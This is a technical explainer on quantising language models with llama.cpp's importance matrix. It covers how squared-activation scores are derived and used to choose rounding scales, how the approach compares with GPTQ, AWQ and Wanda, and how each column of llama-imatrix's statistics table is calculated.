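# Activation importance and sparsity statistics in quantised language models

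## What are quantised models, activations and importance scores?

Quantising a neural network means storing its numbers with fewer bits, which rounds them. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with eight billion of them fills about 15 GiB at 16 bits each. At between four and five bits each, they fit into less than 5 GiB, which many laptops can hold in memory. The rounding makes the model's predictions a little worse, but rounding some weights does much less harm than rounding others. Compression tools therefore often run sample text through the model first and record the size of the numbers that reach each part of it, though size alone may not show how much a part matters. The best-known record of this kind is the importance matrix of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers.

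### One token through a layer

A language model predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It turns every token into a list of numbers called the main vector, or residual stream. The main vector has 4,096 numbers in the Llama model that *Implementing Llama Model Architecture* describes. It passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer adds its output to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the main vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

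A layer stores its weights in several arrays called tensors. The layer first normalises a copy of the main vector by rescaling it to a standard overall size. It then multiplies this copy by three tensors, attn_q, attn_k and attn_v, to produce a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and averages their values, counting the closest matches most heavily. This step, called attention, moves information between tokens. A fourth tensor, attn_output, projects the average back to the length of the main vector, and the layer adds the result to that vector.

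The feed-forward half of the layer handles each token separately. It normalises the updated main vector and multiplies it by two tensors, ffn_gate and ffn_up. Both produce long lists of equal length, which the layer combines into one list, and ffn_down projects that list back to the main vector. With x for the normalised vector, the whole calculation is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

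where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. SiLU is the function g/(1 + e^(−g)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones towards zero. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up this step, describes the design as the most widely adopted gated variant in modern language models, and cites Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral.

Each entry in the combined list is a neuron. If a neuron's gate value for some token is 2 and its up value is 1.5, SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76, and the neuron's activation is 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. If the gate value were −4 instead, the activation would be only −0.11. The layer then multiplies the neuron's column of ffn_down by the activation and adds the product to the main vector. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) defines a neuron by three sets of weights: a row of the gate tensor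 and a row of the up tensor, which determine how strongly it activates, and a column of the down tensor, which determines what it adds.

That is why a neuron's activation is also an input channel of ffn_down. A channel is one coordinate of a tensor's input vector, and it is multiplied by exactly one column of that tensor's weights. Every tensor has channels, but only those of ffn_down are neurons. The channels of ffn_gate and ffn_up are coordinates of the normalised main vector. Both tensors receive the same vector, so records of their inputs are identical. Likewise, attn_q, attn_k and attn_v share an input vector, so their records are identical to one another.

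*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that most neurons in gated models stay close to zero on most tokens and occasionally take a large value of either sign. A few tokens can therefore largely determine an average taken over many.

### Rounding a block of weights

Four neighbouring weights in one row of a tensor might be −0.80, 0.31, 0.07 and −0.24. Four bits can represent sixteen values, so a simple scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7 and keeps one scale for the block. With a scale of 0.1, the four whole numbers are −8, 3, 1 and −2. Multiplying them by the scale gives −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and −0.20. The first weight is unchanged, and the last is off by 0.04.

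Because the weights in a block share a scale, one large weight causes the others to be rounded more coarsely. If the first weight were −3.20, the scale would have to rise to 0.4, and the other three would come back as 0.40, 0 and −0.40. Smaller blocks limit this effect because fewer weights share each scale, but the extra scales take up space. According to *Tensor Encoding Schemes*, a page on the llama.cpp wiki, each block in Q4_0, the project's oldest 4-bit type, holds 32 weights and a 16-bit scale. That makes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits per block, or 4.5 bits per weight.

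Each extra bit halves the distance between neighbouring values, which cuts the average squared rounding error to about a quarter under the usual approximation. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) applies this approximation to llama.cpp's quantisation types and notes that llama.cpp mainly quantises weights. Activations generally stay in floating point, though some routines round them briefly during a calculation.

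Each of the four weights in the example multiplies a different channel. An error of 0.04 in a weight changes the tensor's output by 0.004 if the channel's activation is 0.1, and by 0.8 if it is 20, which is why activations are recorded.

### File format and mixed precision

llama.cpp reads models from GGUF files. The format comes from ggml, the software library underneath the program, and a single file contains the tensors together with all the information needed to load them. Tensor names follow a pattern: blk.12.ffn_down.weight is the down projection of layer 12, counting from zero. Each tensor also has its own entry for the type of number it stores, so one file can hold tensors of different precision.

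Names such as Q4_K_M denote mixes of this kind. The Q4_K type groups weights into super-blocks of 256, each divided into eight blocks with a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum per block, and uses 4.5 bits per weight. Q6_K uses about 6.6. A Q4_K_M file stores most tensors as Q4_K but promotes some to Q6_K. According to the llama.cpp source code, the promoted tensors in a typical Llama model are the output tensor, which produces the final token probabilities, and the attn_v and ffn_down tensors in the first eighth of the layers, the last eighth and every third layer in between, which makes 16 layers in a 32-layer model. The normalisation weights stay unquantised. In the measurements in llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation, Llama 3.1 8B averages 4.89 bits per weight as Q4_K_M and the file takes up 4.58 GiB, compared with 14.96 GiB at 16 bits.

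These promotions are based on a belief about which tensors rounding harms most. A comment in the code describes attn_v and similar tensors as "more sensitive to quantization", and the layer rule depends only on a layer's position, whatever the model. One user calls the file "a bunch of empirical heuristics" in the project's GitHub discussion *explanation of the choice behind selective quantization + IQ quant grid*.

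*Kimi K2.6 GGUF* offers a version of a very large model, with a mix of bit widths chosen to match the 4-bit version that the model's developer, Moonshot, had released. The mix uses about 4 bits for the routed experts, which are the alternative feed-forward networks the model selects from for each token, and 8 bits for everything else. It averages 4.55 bits per weight and uses no importance matrix.

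### Calibration text and importance scores

Calibration text is the sample that a tool runs through the model to collect activations, for example a few hundred passages from Wikipedia. llama.cpp's tool squares each activation and averages the squares for each channel of every tensor. This average is the channel's importance score. If a channel's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0.1 and 3, its score is (0 + 0 + 0.01 + 9)/4, or about 2.25, and the last token accounts for nearly all of it. Squaring also discards the sign, so activations of 3 and −3 count equally.

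An importance score depends on both the model and the text used to measure it. A neuron that responds to Python code may have a score near zero on Wikipedia and a high one on a programming forum. The Qwen developers' *llama.cpp* guide recommends measuring scores on text representative of the intended use.

The amount of text seems to matter less. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation compares importance matrices made from a thousand to ten million tokens of Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Contributors used each matrix to quantise Llama 3 8B to the roughly 3-bit mix Q2_K. All the matrices helped by a similar amount, and larger samples brought no consistent gain. But the contributors also tested the quantised models on Wikitext, so the comparison is little evidence of how a model performs when it is calibrated on one kind of text and used on another.

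### Perplexity and KL divergence

Both of the usual measures of damage start from the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. Perplexity looks only at the token that actually came next in a test text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big)$$

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th actual token. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options each time. Lower is better. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, works out two short sentences: one in which nearly every word was easy to predict scores 1.043, and one with several surprising words scores 2.419.

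KL divergence measures how much the quantised model's token probabilities differ from the original's. At each position, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over the whole vocabulary, where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the quantised model's. The reported figure is the average over positions, and it is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities.

A small example shows why people use both perplexity and KL divergence. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5 at two successive positions, so its perplexity is 2. If the quantised model gives the actual tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3125, one prediction has improved and the other has worsened, but the perplexity is still exactly 2. The KL divergence is 0.15, because both predictions have changed. localbench, in *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, prefers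 KL divergence for this reason. However, KL divergence does not measure quality. *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)* describes a model closer to the original as "just more similar".

The table below shows measurements for Llama 3 8B from llama.cpp's documentation. The 16-bit model has a perplexity of 6.23 on the Wikitext-2 test set. The quantised versions were made without an importance matrix. The last column gives the share of positions at which the quantised model and the original agree on the most probable token.

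| Type | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 7.96 | 6.23 | 0.001 | 97.7% |
| Q6_K | 6.14 | 6.25 | 0.005 | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 6.41 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| Q2_K | 2.96 | 9.75 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

Quantisation damage grows slowly at first and then fast as precision falls. Perplexity does not always reflect differences in what a model can do. Kurt measured a perplexity of 7.43 for each of three 5-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 75.7 to 79.1. Some of that spread may be noise, since Kurt warns that modest differences on a finite benchmark can be accidental.

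### Three meanings of "important"

The llama.cpp documentation calls squared activations "importance scores". In that sense, a component is important if its activations are large in magnitude. An engineer deciding how to allocate bits wants to know a component's sensitivity, which is how much perplexity or KL divergence rises when its weights are rounded. A researcher trying to explain a model's behaviour wants to know the component's causal effect, which is how the output changes when the component is removed (an ablation) and the rest of the model continues to run. A component can rank high on one of these measures and low on the others, as some invented neurons show.

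A neuron whose activation is 50 on every token has an importance score of 2,500, probably among the highest in the model. But if its column in ffn_down contains only zeros, rounding leaves the column unchanged, and removing the neuron doesn't affect the output because its contribution is always 50 × 0 = 0.

Next, suppose a quiet neuron has a steady activation of 0.5 and a score of 0.25. The only nonzero weight in its column is the −0.80 that was rounded without error in the block above, so the neuron adds −0.40 to one coordinate of the main vector. Suppose also that later layers depend on this contribution to keep the model answering in English. Removing the neuron would then change the language of the reply, even though quantising its column does no harm.

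It takes a pair of neurons to show sensitivity to quantisation without any effect from removal. Both neurons have an activation of 1 on every token, and their weight columns cancel, so where one has 0.24, the other has −0.24. Removing both changes nothing. But the two weights can lie in different blocks, and with scales of 0.1 and 0.15 they are rounded to 0.20 and −0.30. The pair then adds −0.10 instead of 0, and if a later layer amplifies that coordinate, the output gets worse.

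There is still some reason to expect a connection in real models. Large activations magnify rounding errors. If a neuron's activation is exactly zero throughout a text, the neuron adds nothing to the main vector, so errors in its ffn_down column cannot affect the output on that text, and neither can removing the neuron. For neurons between that extreme and the neuron with an activation of 50, arithmetic alone does not determine how activation size relates to sensitivity or causal effect. It remains an open question when large activations are good evidence of sensitivity to rounding and when, if ever, they are good evidence of causal effect.

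## Why does a squared activation measure what a rounding error costs?

For a single tensor, we can calculate how a channel's activations turn rounding errors into output errors. The importance score follows from that calculation if we ignore how channels vary together, an approximation that is sometimes badly wrong.

### The error in one output number

Each number in a tensor's output comes from one row of its weights. If the row is w and a token's input vector is x, the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one term per channel. Quantisation replaces w with w + δ, where δ lists the rounding errors, and so moves the output by δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …. Squaring this shift and averaging over the calibration text gives

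$$E=\Big\langle\big(\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i x_i\big)^2\Big\rangle=\sum_i\sum_j \delta_i\,\delta_j\,\langle x_i x_j\rangle=\delta^{\top}C\,\delta$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over tokens. C is a square array with one row and one column per channel, and its entry C_ij is the mean product of channels i and j. Up to this point the formula is exact. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, call this objective "by far the most popular one" for quantising weights. They also point out that the errors of different outputs simply add up, so it is enough to study one row at a time.

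The diagonal entry C_ii is the mean of x_i², which is the channel's importance score. Keeping only the diagonal leaves

$$E_{\text{diag}}=\sum_i C_{ii}\,\delta_i^{2}$$

The score is therefore the mean squared output error caused by each unit of squared rounding error in that channel's weight. Suppose two channels have mean squared activations of 100 and 1, and rounding shifts the weight on each by 0.1. The first shift causes a mean squared output error of 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, and the second causes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. Typical activations in the first channel are ten times as large, but the error is a hundred times as large because the shift in the output is proportional to the activation and the formula squares that shift.

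If each channel could have its own rounding grid, the first channel should have a finer one. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy show that the best spacing is proportional to 1/√C_ii when the channels are uncorrelated and precision is high. The saving depends on the ratio of the scores' arithmetic mean (here 50.5) to their geometric mean (here 10), and is ½ log₂(50.5/10), or about 1.2 bits per weight for the same error. llama.cpp's formats don't allow this because they give every weight in a block the same number of bits. The program uses the scores in a more limited way.

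### Channels that vary together

The diagonal formula drops every term in which i and j differ. Suppose two channels always have equal activations, with a mean square of 1, so that all four entries of C are 1. If the rounding errors are +0.1 and −0.1, their effects cancel on every token and the mean squared output error is 0, but the diagonal formula gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If both errors are +0.1, the output changes by 0.2 times the activation, so the mean squared output error is 0.04, twice what the formula gives.

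The pair of cancelling neurons in the previous section is an example of this. Both had an activation of 1 on every token, and rounding changed their weights by −0.04 and −0.06. The diagonal formula predicts a squared output error of 0.0016 + 0.0036 = 0.0052, but the output actually moved by 0.10, a squared error of 0.01. C contains products of raw activations rather than of deviations from the mean, so any two channels with steady, nonzero activations have a large off-diagonal entry. This includes these two neurons, even though their activations never vary and so are not correlated in the statistical sense.

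Ordentlich and Polyanskiy observe that the activations of language models often have a low-dimensional structure, meaning that many channels vary together. They found that C was singular for some layers of Llama-3-8B on Wikipedia text. Some combinations of rounding errors in those layers therefore have no effect on the layer's output for that text, like the errors of +0.1 and −0.1 above.

The diagonal formula still predicts the average effect of ordinary rounding reasonably well. In the example of the two equal channels, the average of 0 and 0.04 is 0.02, exactly what the formula predicts. If the errors in different channels are independent and average zero, every cross term δ_i δ_j C_ij also averages zero, however closely the channels are related. Rounding to the nearest value on a fine grid roughly meets these conditions. Rounding at two or three bits fits them less well, because many small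 weights become zero and the errors follow the pattern of the weights. The formula also can't help choose which way to round, because it gives the same value for the harmful pair of errors and the harmless one.

One reason to drop the cross terms is the size of the full array C. The ffn_down tensor in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 input channels, so it has 14,336 importance scores, which take about 57 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The full array has 205 million entries and takes more than 800 megabytes at the same precision. *WUSH* (2025) gives the time to compute the full array as proportional to the number of tokens times the square of the number of channels. The scores need only one multiplication per channel for each token.

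According to *NeUQI* (2025), a method for choosing the scale and offset of a rounding grid, the array is harder to use than to compute. *H-Scale* (2026), which chooses scales for the 4-bit floating-point format NVFP4, attributes this to the off-diagonal entries, which make the best scale for one group of weights depend on the scales of all the others. Suppose a row has 128 groups, each with 20 candidate scales. A program that ignores the off-diagonal entries can choose each group's scale separately, in 2,560 trials, but one that includes them would have to consider 20¹²⁸ combinations. Both methods therefore minimise the diagonal sum.

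### One tensor and one text

The derivation covers the squared error in one tensor's output, averaged over the calibration text, but not the effect of that error on the model's predictions. Adding up E over the rows counts every output coordinate equally, although later layers may amplify one coordinate and suppress another. For the same reason, the formula can't be used to compare the harm from errors in different tensors. A squared error of 1.0 in attn_v may harm the next-token probabilities much more or much less than the same error in ffn_down.

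The activations in C also come from the unquantised model. After quantisation, the tensor receives slightly different inputs because the layers before it also have errors. If a channel stays at zero throughout the calibration text, errors in that channel get zero weight, however much they would affect the output on another text.

Even within one tensor, the calculation requires δ as well as the score, and δ depends on the weights and the grid.

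### How llama.cpp collects the sums

Iwan Kawrakow (ikawrakow on GitHub) introduced the importance matrix to llama.cpp in January 2024, in pull request 4861 and several related changes. In *Add importance matrix calculation to non-CPU back-ends* (ikawrakow, 2024), he says the matrix is meant to make quantisation more accurate. At that point the tool ran only on the CPU, so experimenting with different calibration texts was slow.

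The tool monitors the matrix multiplications as the model processes the text, and keeps a running total of squared activations for each channel along with a count of tokens. The current file format stores totals and counts separately, so the tool can merge files from several texts by adding the totals together and the counts together.

Models with routed experts need separate totals for each expert, because the experts process different tokens. An expert that the model rarely selects gets its scores from few tokens, and one that it never selects has no data, which triggers a warning. When llama.cpp later quantises a tensor of experts, it handles each expert separately, using that expert's scores.

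By default, the tool cuts the text into chunks of 512 tokens. ikawrakow (2024) reports in the discussion of pull request 4969 that this length works best. A matrix made from 512-token chunks gave slightly lower perplexity than one made from 8,192-token chunks, even when the test used 8,192 tokens of context.

The tool normally skips output.weight, the output tensor. The llama.cpp documentation says only that quantising this tensor without the matrix is "typically" better, and an early version of the llama.cpp page presented the rule as its author's experience. The derivation doesn't explain the exception. If anything, it should fit this tensor best, since no later layer can amplify or cancel the errors. llama.cpp usually stores output.weight at about 6 bits, which leaves little error for the scores to reduce. That might explain why the matrix would help only slightly, but not why it would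 make things worse.

### How the quantiser uses the scores

The scores affect the choice of scales. Kawrakow, in *Add ability to use importance matrix for all k-quants*, added the code that applies them to the types from Q3_K to Q6_K. For Q4_K and Q5_K, the January 2024 code gives each weight w_i in a row the factor

$$\omega_i = C_{ii}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2 + w_i^{2}}$$

where σ² is the mean squared weight in the super-block of 256. The quantiser then looks for the scale and minimum that make the sum of ω_i δ_i² small. For Q3_K, the code doubles σ². For Q6_K it uses C_ii alone, as in the derivation, and the line with the square root is still there but commented out.

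For a Q4_K tensor, the program goes through each super-block in the following order:

1. It computes ω for the 32 weights in each block.
2. It tries a series of candidate scales for the block and keeps the scale and minimum with the lowest weighted error.
3. It rounds the eight scales and eight minimums to 6 bits each.
4. It rounds every weight to the nearest value that the stored scale and minimum allow.

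The last step doesn't use the scores. They influence the rounded weights only by moving the grid, and the program never rounds a weight away from its nearest grid point to offset an error elsewhere. People have often misunderstood this. bartowski, who publishes quantised models on Hugging Face, posted a correction after telling people that the matrix decides how many bits each weight gets. ExLlamaV2, a different program, does allocate bits, whereas llama.cpp searches for scales by something close to brute force.

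The block from the previous section shows how importance scores can change the scale the search chooses. Its weights are −0.80, 0.31, 0.07 and −0.24. A scale of 0.1 turns them into −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and −0.20, with a total squared error of 0.0026. A scale of 0.12 gives −0.84, 0.36, 0.12 and −0.24, with a total of 0.0066, so a quantiser without activation data would choose 0.1. If the importance scores are 1, 1, 1 and 100, the last weight's error of 0.04 at a scale of 0.1 contributes 100 × 0.0016 = 0.16, and the weighted total is 0.161. A scale of 0.12 reproduces the last weight exactly, so its total is still 0.0066. The better choice is now 0.12, although it makes the other three weights less accurate. Including the square-root factor doesn't change this choice.

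That factor does not come from the derivation. It gives large weights extra influence, as the quantiser already did before it had any activation data. Without a matrix, Q4_K uses √σ² + |w_i| as the factor. In an interview at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, Kawrakow explained the reasoning behind such choices and accepted a friend's description of the work as "numerology" (*history and advances of quantization in llama cpp*, 2025). Kawrakow said the main difficulty is that it isn't clear what loss a quantiser should minimise. Early on, Kawrakow solved the rounding problem for each block exactly, and the models came out worse than with an empirical search that stopped partway. This can only happen if the loss is a poor measure of model quality. Kawrakow thought exact solutions might be somewhat more stable now that there is an importance matrix, which gives "a little bit of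 indication on which weights are more important".

For types such as IQ2_XXS and IQ1_S, which use roughly two bits per weight or fewer, the program requires importance scores. If a tensor has none, the program stops with an error and a warning that the result would otherwise be "garbage". The token embeddings and output.weight are exempt.

Pull request 4969 extended the method to llama.cpp's older types and tested four of them on five models. The figures below show how much the weighting can help, giving the increase in perplexity over the 16-bit original for two of those models. Q4_1 and Q5_1 store a minimum as well as a scale for each block, so they use half a bit more per weight than Q4_0 and Q5_0.

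| Type | Llama 2 7B, no matrix | Llama 2 7B, matrix | Mistral 7B, no matrix | Mistral 7B, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 | 2.86% | 1.95% | 2.22% | 1.88% |
| Q4_1 | 3.50% | 1.08% | 2.32% | 0.94% |
| Q5_0 | 0.53% | 0.28% | 0.45% | 0.33% |
| Q5_1 | 0.85% | 0.22% | 0.36% | 0.23% |

The increase shrank in all twenty comparisons, by 11% to 87%. The matrix also removed an anomaly in which Q4_1 did worse than Q4_0 on both of these models despite using more bits.

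The gains for Q4_0 and Q5_0 may not all come from the weighting. The same pull request added a guard against problems in the first few ffn_down tensors, described in a code comment as "craziness", that can occur even with a matrix. When a matrix is present, the guard stores the first eighth of the ffn_down tensors as Q4_1 or Q5_1. Most of the largest improvements are in files that already use Q4_1 or Q5_1, which the guard doesn't change, so better scales are the most likely explanation for those.

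### Older methods built on the same formula

The idea of pricing a change to a weight by a second derivative is much older than language models. Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1989, was a method for pruning, that is, removing weights from a trained network. At a minimum of the training loss the first derivatives are zero, so the effect of a small change δ is about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the array of second derivatives. LeCun and colleagues kept only the diagonal of H. Removing a weight means setting δ_i = −w_i, and the predicted increase in the loss is

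$$\tfrac12\,H_{ii}\,w_i^{2}$$

H here describes the training loss of the whole network, whereas C describes the output of one tensor. The Hessian of the error in that output is 2C. C takes far less computation to obtain because it needs only forward passes through the model, but it lacks the link to the model's predictions that Optimal Brain Damage had.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, by Hassibi and Stork (1993), restored the off-diagonal entries. It asked how the remaining weights should change to make up for the removal of one of them. After the best adjustment, the predicted increase is

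$$\frac{w_i^{2}}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

If H is diagonal, the i-th diagonal entry of its inverse is 1/H_ii, and the formula reduces to the one above. If the channels are correlated, the rounding error has a smaller effect because adjusting other weights can partly compensate for it.

GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied this to rounding and used the full array C. It rounds the weights of a row one after another. Whenever rounding changes a weight by δ_i, GPTQ adjusts each weight j that it has not yet rounded by

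$$\delta_i\,\frac{[C^{-1}]_{ji}}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

*BPDQ* (2026) explains that recomputing the inverse after every step would take too much computation for a large model, so GPTQ factorises it into a triangular array and uses that instead. In the example of the two equal channels, an error of +0.1 in the first weight makes GPTQ lower the second by almost exactly 0.1 before rounding it. Rounding the second weight then introduces another error, which no later weight can offset.

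GPTQ only approximates the best possible rounding, which Ordentlich and Polyanskiy describe as computationally hard to find. They note that GPTQ is equivalent to older algorithms from communications engineering and computer science. At high precision, it comes close to the optimum. Using activations from Llama-3-8B and a random rotation of the channels, they estimate that GPTQ needs at most about 0.1 bit per weight more than their own method, WaterSIC, which is within 0.25 bit of the theoretical limit. Their theory treats the weights as random Gaussian numbers, which they consider largely realistic for current models.

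AWQ, by Lin and colleagues (2023), left the rounding alone and changed the units. Multiplying a channel's weights by a factor s_i and dividing its activations by the same factor leaves the tensor's output unchanged:

$$w_i x_i = (s_i w_i)\cdot\frac{x_i}{s_i}$$

But a rounding error δ_i in the enlarged weight is now multiplied by a smaller activation, so it adds only C_ii δ_i²/s_i² to the output error. With s_i = 2, the rounding error that added 1.0 in the first example would add 0.25. This works as long as the larger weights don't make the block's scale coarser. AWQ therefore sets s_i to the channel's mean absolute activation raised to a power between 0 and 1, trying different powers and keeping the one with the smallest output error. The identity also implies that rescaling can change a channel's importance score without changing what the model computes.

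Wanda, by Sun and colleagues (2023), returned to pruning. It ranks the weights in each row by

$$|w_i|\,\lVert x_i\rVert_2$$

where the second factor is the square root of the channel's summed squared activations. Yi and Richtárik (2025), in *Symmetric Pruning for Large Language Models*, remark that Wanda performed very well but lacked a thorough theoretical foundation. The diagonal formula supplies part of one. Removing a weight gives δ_i = −w_i and a cost of C_ii w_i², which is the square of Wanda's quantity divided by the number of tokens. Within a row, the two rankings are identical. Unlike the importance score, Wanda's ranking includes the weight. The weights in the previous section's all-zero column would therefore rank last, despite that neuron's score of 2,500.

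### The importance matrix in other software

By 2026, the method had spread beyond llama.cpp. vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once, has a companion compression library with an option called imatrix_mse. vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* describes how it collects the mean squared activation of each input channel and then tries different ranges for each group of weights, choosing the one with the smallest value of

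$$\sum_i C_{ii}\,|\hat w_i - w_i|^{p}$$

where ŵ_i is the rounded weight. The derivation requires p = 2. The default listed in vLLM's *llmcompressor.observers.imatrix* is 2.8, which makes an error twice as large count about seven times as much instead of four. By default, the code also multiplies each term by √(w_i² + m²), where m is the largest absolute weight in the group. This resembles the extra factor in llama.cpp. Both programs thus start from the derived score and add adjustments that the derivation doesn't justify.

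vLLM's guide compares the option with older methods on Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits per weight, in groups of 128. The 16-bit model has a perplexity of 6.24 on WikiText-2. Plain rounding to the nearest value raises it to 6.96, GPTQ to 6.92, AWQ to 6.89 and imatrix_mse to 6.85. Combining GPTQ with imatrix_mse gives 6.83.

The importance scores therefore recover 0.11 of the 0.72 lost to plain rounding, on one model and one test text. The diagonal beats GPTQ, which uses all of C, but imatrix_mse chooses the range of the grid, while GPTQ chooses how to round once the range is fixed. The comparison suggests that a good range mattered more in this test than compensating for errors between channels. It does not show how much the missing cross terms would improve the choice of range.

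## How is each statistic in the report calculated?

The importance matrix of Llama-2-13B, a model with 40 layers, contains about 1.8 million scores, one for every channel of 280 tensors. llama.cpp's llama-imatrix tool summarises them in a table with one row per tensor when run with the option --show-statistics. In this mode, the tool needs only an existing importance-matrix file and loads neither the model nor any text. It therefore calculates every figure in the table from the stored sums of squared activations and the token counts, without using the weights or their rounding errors.

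### From one percentage to thirteen columns

EAddario (2025) proposed the option in *imatrix* (pull request 12718) on 2 April 2025 to show which tensors and layers contribute most to a model. The first version averaged the scores within each tensor and expressed each average as a percentage of the sum of all the averages. In the accompanying example, which used an 8-billion-parameter model, the output tensor received 13.9% and the ffn_down tensor of layer 0 received 0.0002%.

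Two other llama.cpp developers doubted that these percentages measured influence. jukofyork suspected they mostly followed the growth of the main vector from layer to layer. compilade objected that mean squared activations can't be compared across tensors without normalisation, because the weights also affect how much an activation matters.

The kind of rescaling that AWQ uses shows why compilade was right. A layer's learned normalisation weights multiply the main vector's coordinates before they reach attn_q, attn_k and attn_v. Doubling those normalisation weights and halving every weight in the three tensors leaves the layer's output unchanged but quadruples the three tensors' importance scores.

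EAddario agreed that the percentages tracked the growth of the scores rather than influence, and on 13 April replaced them with the sum of the scores and most of the current columns. The option still had to work with every existing importance matrix, which ruled out collecting anything new. However, compilade pointed out that the files keep only sums of squares, and that measures such as the plain mean or the skewness would be useful additions.

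EAddario later added cosine similarity and per-layer averages, and rebuilt the code for the GGUF version of the importance-matrix file, which llama.cpp (2025) adopted on 19 July. The finished option followed within about a week, in a commit also titled *imatrix*.

Using the sum does not resolve compilade's objection, because the sum is only the average multiplied by the number of channels. EAddario's model page *Experimental layer-wise quantization of Qwen/Qwen3-8B* recommends comparing only tensors of the same type, such as attn_k in layer 10 with attn_k in layer 7, but not attn_k with ffn_down. The current table likewise groups rows by tensor type and sorts each group by the sum. The doubling trick applies even within one type, because layer 10 can have larger normalisation weights and smaller tensor weights than layer 7.

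### The columns for two small tensors

The table below gives each column's formula and possible range, and its value for two invented four-channel tensors. The even tensor has importance scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the lopsided tensor has 3.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. In the formulas, sᵢ is the score of channel i and pᵢ is sᵢ divided by the sum of the tensor's scores.

| Column | Formula | Range | Even | Lopsided |
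|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ(Act²) | sum of all sᵢ | 0 upwards | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Min | smallest sᵢ | 0 to μ | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Max | largest sᵢ | μ to Σ(Act²) | 1.00 | 3.97 |
| μ | Σ(Act²) / N | 0 upwards | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| σ | √(mean of sᵢ² − μ²) | 0 to μ√(N − 1) | 0 | 1.71 |
| % Active | share of channels with sᵢ > 0.00001 | 0 to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| N | number of channels | 1 upwards | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 0 to log₂ N | 2.00 | 0.08 |
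| E (norm) | Entropy / log₂ N | 0 to 100% | 100% | 3.8% |
| ZD | share of channels with (sᵢ − μ)/σ > 1 | 0 to just under 50% | 0% | 25% |
| CosSim | similarity to the same tensor one layer earlier | 0 to 1 | – | 0.50 |

The CosSim value is calculated as if the even tensor belongs to one layer and the lopsided tensor is its counterpart in the next layer. The two remaining columns of the printout give the layer number and the tensor's name.

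### Sum, mean and extremes

By the previous section's diagonal formula, the expected squared error in the output is Σ(Act²) times the mean square of the rounding errors in a row of weights, provided those errors are independent, average zero and all have the same mean square. With errors of about 0.04, both invented tensors would have an expected squared output error of 0.0016 × 4 = 0.0064. Early versions labelled the column Σ(Bias), but it is unrelated to the bias terms that some models add to a tensor's output.

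Ranking tensors by the sum instead of the mean favours those with many channels. In the last layer of Llama-2-13B-chat, ffn_down has a higher sum than attn_q (1,291 against 927). But ffn_down has 13,824 channels and attn_q has only 5,120, so attn_q has the higher mean (0.181 against 0.093).

llama.cpp's documentation describes Min and Max as the smallest and largest squared activations. In the code they are the smallest and largest channel averages. The first section's channel with activations of 0, 0, 0.1 and 3 would compete for Max with its score of about 2.25, not with the 9 from its last token. Similarly, σ measures how much the scores differ between channels, and gives no information about how much a channel varies from token to token.

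N is the number of channels, not the number of tokens. For routed experts, it counts the channels of all the experts in a tensor, so a tensor with 128 experts of 768 channels each has an N of 98,304. The program divides each expert's totals by that expert's own token count. An expert that processed ten tokens therefore contributes as much to Σ(Act²) as one that processed ten thousand, if their averages are the same.

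An expert that processed no tokens has a count of zero, which used to crash the program through a division by zero. llama.cpp release b8533 (2026) skips such counts. When llama.cpp reads files in the older, pre-GGUF format, it fills gaps with a neutral score of 1 for every channel. This is harmless during quantisation, where only the relative sizes of scores within an expert matter. In the statistics, however, a score of 1 can be far above normal, so an unused expert may appear to be the most active one in the tensor.

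The current version also prints μ and σ to only two decimal places. Many tensors have mean scores below 0.005, which appear as 0.00. Dividing Σ(Act²) by N recovers the missing digits.

### Share active

A channel counts as active if its importance score exceeds 0.00001, which corresponds to a steady activation of about 0.003. EAddario's April 2025 description gave a threshold of 0.000001, so percentages from that time may be higher than the current program would print for the same file.

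One token can be enough to make a channel count as active. Over a calibration text of 335,360 tokens, a channel with an activation of 2 on one token and zero on all the others has a score of 4/335,360, or about 0.000012, and counts as active. Even when a high share of channels is active, many of them may therefore be zero on almost every token.

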